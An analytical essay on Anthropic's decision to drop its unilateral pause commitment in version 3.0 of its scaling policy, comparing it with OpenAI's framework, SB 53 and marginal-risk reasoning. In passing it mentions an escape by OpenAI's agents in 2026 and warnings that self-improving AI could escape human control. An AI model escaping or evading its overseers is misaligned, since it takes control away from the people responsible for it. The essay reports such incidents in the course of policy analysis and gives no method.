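Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, according to GovAI. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His main argument is that the old promise distorted the company's judgement about risk.

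The next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need these safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build them that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model needed them could therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

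Karnofsky also argues that a distant target motivates people poorly. The earlier level was difficult but within reach, and it got many departments to cooperate on making the models hard to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. The next level was so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

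A third problem is that a lab may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests. The old policy would have made Anthropic pause as soon as it could no longer rule out the danger. Karnofsky expects that a lab pausing at that point would persuade few people and would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky's account is valuable because he was there, and it doesn't flatter his employer. But he reports a pressure rather than a wrong decision, and he was arguing for a change he had spent a year promoting. Anthropic could also have remedied the distortion by keeping the pause and letting an outside evaluator decide when the threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky had reasons to hesitate, since no well-established organisation existed for the job and a bad decision could be very damaging. Still, his argument counts against combining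 a heavy penalty with self-assessment, and Anthropic chose to remove the penalty rather than the self-assessment.

The new approach has had at least one success. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027, but it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. So a lab can do difficult safety work without threatening to stop if it fails. But Anthropic chose the target and graded the result, and a much better test would be a goal that, unlike this one, required it to delay a model.

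### Three options and three objections

GovAI compares three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the promise and paused when its safeguards weren't ready. In the company's view, it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause. That would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
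- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

GovAI prefers the third option, although it first reacted rather negatively to the change. It had already thought a pause was unlikely, and it thinks being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep.

The comparison is a little unfair to the second option. Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic proceed on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, so the incentive to understate that risk remains. The approval rules may restrain that incentive, but Anthropic could have attached the same rules to the old escape clause. METR's original 2023 proposal went further and would have required a lab using the clause to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that this would have caused much alarm, because the evidence would probably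 still have been ambiguous.

One objection to dropping the promise is that it lowers trust in all the company's other promises. GovAI largely accepts Anthropic's justification but agrees that some people have lost trust for this reason. The timing helps Anthropic because, by its own account, the situation in which pausing alone would do harm hadn't yet arisen, so it withdrew before the promise fell due. Similarly, if Procrastinate backs out a month before the deadline, the student can still find another reviewer. But people who had joined Anthropic or defended it because of the promise couldn't easily undo those decisions.

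Lower trust can also give rivals less reason to stop first, because they are less confident that Anthropic would follow. Anthropic's openness may limit this damage, since the company still says it would match rivals that can show they are careful. A pledge that nobody believed would not have helped coordination either.

Another objection is that other companies may weaken their own policies. GovAI worries that they will copy Anthropic's removal of the pause but not its risk reports and roadmaps. Anthropic's policy is already a partial copy of the ideal, and a partial copy of that policy would probably be worse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and any lab could use the same excuse. But it would be hard to prove that Anthropic caused a later change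 elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, already had a clause about its rivals ten months before version 3.0.

The remaining objection, which GovAI raises, is that a real pause could have convinced others that the risks were serious and prompted collective action. GovAI doesn't expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk while justifying deployment. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks that under present conditions a lab that paused alone would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that a leading lab can propose a joint pause more credibly than one that has already stopped.

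Nobody has tested either prediction. The closest case is OpenAI's partial pause in 2026, but that followed an escape by its agents that was clearly a problem. A pause based on ambiguous test results might get a very different response. Karnofsky accepts that a lab could be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, so he and GovAI disagree more about whether a lab can specify the right moment in advance than about whether a pause can be a useful signal.

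### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

A lab meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one.

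*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed over two weeks. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up on 5 November. On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

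Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy lists five things that it will do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- assess its models systematically for signs of misalignment
- become better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants
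- publish its progress on all of these in risk reports, with outside review

None of these is a pause, and the policy sets no deadline for them. Anthropic had reached the jailbreak goal a month earlier, at least for biological weapons. It recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry at the same threshold. Under that standard, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither hostile states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other developers don't.

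Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish further reports. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Under the old policy, crossing this threshold could have led to a pause. GovAI notes that version 3.0 took its definition of the threshold from the higher of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, and Karnofsky thought that the safeguards for that level couldn't be put in place without a long pause. Anthropic would then have had to pause, use its escape clause, or argue that it hadn't crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, crossing it brought only modest duties, and Anthropic declared that it had done so. This fits Karnofsky's claim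 that a lighter penalty makes it easier to be honest.

It is only weak confirmation, though, because Anthropic had other reasons to speak up. An outside evaluator had just published a similar conclusion, and a company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if it hides something important from investors. Anthropic also reworded the threshold in April and July, so the 2025 policy might not have applied to the same facts. In July it clarified that AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes would not count.

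The August risk report is some evidence against Karnofsky's view. METR thinks the public version understated the acceleration, even though no pause depended on the answer by then. Perhaps even modest duties make a lab slow to declare that it has crossed a threshold, or perhaps the case was close. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

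People can ignore an alarm that requires little of the company raising it. A declaration under the old policy would have been rare, late and impossible to overlook, whereas the one under the new policy came early enough to rest on forecasts and changed little that outsiders could see. Commercial incentives make a voluntary halt at this point especially unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, by a company that expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On this reading, investors are paying for the company to reach the threshold that once called for a pause.

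Anthropic is still open to slowing down together with other labs. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that the company wanted all labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

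### Promises that depend on rivals

If a lab can't credibly promise to stop alone, it can promise to be careful as long as its rivals are. This is the kind of commitment that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three such situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone | That no competitor will soon have such a model |
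| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs | How safe all of those competitors are |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | How well the safeguard works and what it costs |

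The first two promises apply to models past the threshold for automated AI research. The November declaration may have put them into effect, but this is unclear because Anthropic based the declaration on a pace of progress and not on a particular model.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one of them can't show that its models are safe. The first promise requires a clear lead, and a lab that is three months ahead can delay by only about three months before its rivals catch up and the promise ends. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to provide it, the chance that all four can is 24%.

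GovAI points out an important change in the starting point of Anthropic's policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and tightens them if its rivals are strict or far behind. With perfect information, two labs following either rule could both end up strict. When neither knows what the other is doing, they keep strict safeguards only under the old rule. If every lab adopted the new rule, each could wait for the others to go first without breaking its promises.

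Karnofsky also writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even what their unreleased models can do. He considers the appendix a statement of intentions with limited benefits and drawbacks, and thinks a real solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could help by certifying to each that the other has met an agreed standard. The labs could also make smaller promises. A lab might promise to delay a training run by 60 days if an evaluator confirms that two named rivals have done the same, and to go first for a trial period. OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release suggests that a racing lab can accept a delay of a month or two. A small promise that a lab keeps may do more good than a large one it breaks, because rivals can see it work and agree to a longer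 delay next time.

### OpenAI's clause and its pledge of computing power

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has its own clause about rivals. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

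OpenAI's clause is usefully narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it depends on a release, which everyone can see, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also keep a higher safety standard than the careless rival, which limits how far that standard can fall. But a lab only slightly better than a reckless one could still be dangerous, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

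OpenAI's earlier pledge of computing power had no such clause. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

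The pledge left OpenAI a lot of room. It was based on the company's computing power in July 2023, so if the total grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total. It also set no yearly minimum, so the company could put off most of the spending for years. Even so, the number made the failure easier to recognise than if OpenAI had promised only to "prioritise safety". GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals in its roadmap. Such a promise is cheaper to keep than a pause and doesn't require a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. To avoid OpenAI's problem, Anthropic should promise a share of its resources as they grow and have an outsider check the figures every few months.

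### Do laws reward weaker promises?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may change the framework, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

A law that requires developers to keep their safety promises doesn't penalize them for promising little, so it seems to reward vague frameworks. A lab that promises to pause if certain tests go badly takes on a legal risk that a lab promising to "consider appropriate measures" mostly avoids.

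Anthropic's change is weak evidence that this has already happened, even though the company dropped the pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Karnofsky began to push for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed the law. Anthropic had also widened its escape clause in 2024, and OpenAI adopted its own in April 2025. Competition is enough to explain all of these changes. The $1 million fine is also small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow at $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $1 million an hour. But a finding that a lab broke its own safety rules could do it much more harm by damaging its reputation.

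There is better evidence that the law affects how labs write their commitments. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation could protect the company's ability to set high goals in one document without making them enforceable. The enforceable document could also end up containing only what the company is sure to do anyway.

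In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require. OpenAI denied this and regarded the framework's wording as ambiguous. Whoever was right, the dispute gives every lab's lawyers a reason to remove sentences that could be read as firm promises. The law also did some good, since outsiders had a published text to compare with the company's conduct.

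In theory, SB 53 gives labs an incentive to weaken their safety promises, but so far there is no clear case of a lab doing so because of the law. The law can reduce this incentive by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on what each lab promises. SB 53 does this mainly for the topics a framework must cover, not for how strict it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed in 2025, goes further. Its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so Anthropic still has something like a pause commitment under the code. But each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, so it has the same reason to judge generously that Karnofsky described.

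## Testing a lab's claim that ideal conduct would do harm

A lab that decides for itself how much risk is acceptable usually also decides whether stopping would help. Anthropic's reason for not promising to stop is that a pause by one careful lab could make the world less safe. This is second-best reasoning applied to the whole industry. When safeguards fall behind, the first-best outcome is for every developer to pause. If the others refuse, a lab that pauses achieves only its own part of that ideal, which may be worse than continuing.

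### The case against a lone pause

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic makes the argument in a few sentences, which amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. If one lab pauses to improve its safeguards, its rivals will continue.
2. Those rivals have weaker safeguards, and the developers with the weakest will set the pace.
3. The lab that pauses will lose influence and its ability to do safety research.
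4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe.

If a lone pause could do harm in some circumstances, that is a good reason not to promise one in all circumstances. But to justify carrying on in a particular case, a lab has to show that a pause *would* do harm there. The premises don't establish this even if they are all true, because the added risk from rivals and lost research must also exceed the risk that the pause removes.

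### Will rivals continue?

The policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so in July the constraint was a forecast. Anthropic has since declared that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which probably brings the situation closer, but nobody has seen how rivals would respond to a long pause.

People who work at the labs mostly expect the race to continue if one lab slows down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who should know how their own companies would behave.

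The same statement treats the pressure as changeable. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks for preparations rather than a slowdown now.

Several lab leaders also say that they would slow down together. Hassabis and Amodei both suggested this at Davos in January 2026. In July Altman said that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by admitting embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though for legal reasons this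 agreement may need government support. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

Such remarks are easy to make, since a chief executive who doubts that everyone will ever stop gives up nothing by offering to stop if everyone does. But they weaken the claim that labs are forced to race, because each lab's racing is part of the constraint that the others cite. The regulator in the beer market had no control over the tax, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have some control over whether the other two feel they must race. If all three would stop together, none of them can treat the others' racing as fixed without first trying hard to reach an agreement.

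Governments can change the pace too. In 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Both measures restricted the use of finished models and left the labs free to develop new ones. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So the companies can agree on common rules, but this accord did little to change the pace.

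China is a harder problem. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". But an American slowdown doesn't have to wait for China, as long as it is shorter than the American lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

Anthropic may also have reasons other than the race for not stopping. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. The last two would still apply if every rival agreed to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what he said at Davos. If Anthropic wouldn't want to stop even then, it can't justify its refusal by pointing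 to the race.

### Who would take the lead, and what the lab would lose

If Anthropic paused alone, the most capable lab still working would set the pace. That would probably be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and neither is obviously the least careful developer. The developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace only if they were the next most capable, or if the more careful labs had all stopped too, in which case Anthropic would not be pausing alone.

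Anthropic may still be more careful than whichever lab would replace it. The escape of OpenAI's agents is some evidence for this, but Amodei warns against treating it as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If competitors' safeguards are as hard for Anthropic to judge as Karnofsky admits, it can hardly be confident that they are worse.

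Whether the claim about lost research holds depends on how long the pause lasts. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A lab that paused today would keep its current models, so it would have plenty to study at first. Its research would suffer later, as rivals' models began to behave in new ways or as money ran out. A pause of a few months might even increase safety research if the lab moved staff to that work.

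The effect on influence is also mixed. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If Anthropic fell behind, it would therefore lose some of its power to raise standards but do less to speed up the field, and the policy's argument leaves out the second effect.

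Anthropic is already running a small test. In late November it revealed that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which the model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

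So even Anthropic doesn't think that slowing down on its own always does harm. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors will tolerate restraint, because they may have thought the delay too short to matter. Better evidence will be whether, by mid-2027, researchers or customers have left and whether rivals have used the six weeks to pull ahead.

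### Small shares of a large risk

A lab can also defend carrying on by arguing that its marginal risk is small. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis*, and its definition refers to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that nobody can change what the other labs do.

Suppose there are five labs, and each independently has a 3% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. These numbers are invented:

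| What the labs do | Chance of at least one disaster in the year |
|---|---|
| All five continue | 14.1% |
| One stops, and the others carry on as before | 11.5% |
| One stops, and the risk from each of the others rises to 3.6% | 13.6% |
| One stops, and the risk from each of the others rises to 4% | 15.1% |
| Three stop together, and the risk from each of the other two rises to 4% | 7.8% |

If the other labs would take over most of the work of any lab that stops, as in the third row, each lab can truthfully say that it adds only about half a percentage point. The five contributions then sum to about 2.4 points out of 14.1, and no lab accounts for the rest. Even half a point amounts to an average of about 40 million deaths a year if a disaster would kill everyone.

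Anthropic's argument is correct in the fourth row, where a lone pause raises the total risk. This requires each of the other four labs to become at least a quarter more dangerous. But if three labs pause together, the risk falls by almost half, even if the other two react just as strongly. A lab that compares carrying on only with pausing alone may get that comparison right and still miss the joint pause, which is much better than either.

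In such cases, the policy requires extra disclosure and sometimes approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which makes it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly. The company also has to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is fairly small. But the board and the trust have to approve a report only if marginal risk played a "major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether it did. The policy also doesn't require an estimate of how rivals would respond if Anthropic slowed down, and in the example that response makes the difference between 11.5% and 15.1%. The board and the trust could ask for such an estimate before approving a report.

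### An argument that any lab can use

All five labs in the example can make the marginal risk argument at once. Even a careless lab can make it, because it can usually point to another that might be worse. The argument is also convenient for people who profit from continuing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's warning about commercial races but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning this one and preparing to sell shares. The company sold them on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

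The day before, critics made this objection publicly. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

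That remark targets the right part of the argument, since a lab that thinks the world needs its influence can justify almost anything that preserves it. But a motive for making an argument is a reason to check it carefully and doesn't show any premise is false. The signatories also want different things. Some campaign for a pause, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but little evidence of what a lone pause would do.

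Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. The nearest thing to a reply is the essay Amodei published twelve days later, in which he judges Anthropic by whether it makes the total risk lower than it would be without the company. As evidence, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

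Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so this standard is hard to apply. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports the claim that other labs copy good practices, though they can copy a weaker promise just as easily. The assurance that Anthropic would stop is less useful because it includes no test that outsiders could apply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

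Actions that put the lab at a disadvantage are a better reply, since a lab that only wanted an excuse would avoid them. The six-week delay is one example. Anthropic has also pledged to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new pledge to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If the most dangerous systems are six generations away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to only 84 days.

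Häggström's comparison is a good argument for stopping the whole field but a weaker one for stopping a single lab. The comparison involves only one car, whereas if one lab stopped, the others would continue developing AI.

### What the claim must show

A lab that says ideal conduct would do harm should be able to state:

1. what it can't change, how long that will last, and what it has done to try to change it
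2. exactly which conduct it is rejecting, since a six-week delay and an indefinite halt are very different
3. how the constraint makes that conduct harmful, and why the harm exceeds the direct benefit
4. which alternatives it considered, including smaller steps and joint ones
5. what evidence would prove it wrong, and when that evidence should be available

Anyone who wants a racing lab to act like the ideal lab should answer the same questions, because the best conduct for the two may differ.

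The first claim is that Anthropic would do harm by pausing alone until its safeguards catch up. Its rivals probably would continue for now, and Anthropic has made some effort to change that by calling for legislation and giving evaluators access. It has also explained how the harm would arise. But it hasn't shown that the harm would outweigh the benefit. In the five-lab example, that would require every rival to become a quarter more dangerous.

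The policy considers some joint alternatives, in its promises that depend on rivals, but there are others. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and other developers pause related work too. The policy also names no evidence that would refute its argument. Evaluators inside several labs could, for example, report whether any rival slowed down in response to Anthropic's six-week delay. On the present evidence, the claim justifies refusing to promise an indefinite halt whatever rivals do, but not refusing a pause of a few weeks or months.

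The second claim favours ideal conduct. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successors, so perhaps Anthropic should voluntarily wait 60 days instead of 14. The constraint is the same, because rivals might not wait. But this restriction is much narrower than a pause. Anthropic could still sell the new model and use it for safety research, so it would keep most of the income and research that a pause would put at risk.

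The lab could also continue its capabilities research with the previous model. Suppose the new one makes this research 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, the lab does as much as it would have done in 50 days with the new one, so it loses 10 days. With four such models a year it loses 40 days, about as much as the delay it has already accepted for a single model. With a 14-day wait, it loses little more than two days per model, which supports Häggström's complaint that such a wait changes very little.

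The case for Anthropic waiting 60 days on its own therefore looks fairly good, though it could also try 30 days first, or wait longer whenever a rival does the same. The case would weaken if new models began to speed up research much more. If each new model doubled the speed, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 30 days, and four waits in a year would put it four months behind. A less careful lab might well take the lead then, but a wait would also be most valuable then, so Anthropic would have the strongest reason to seek a joint one.
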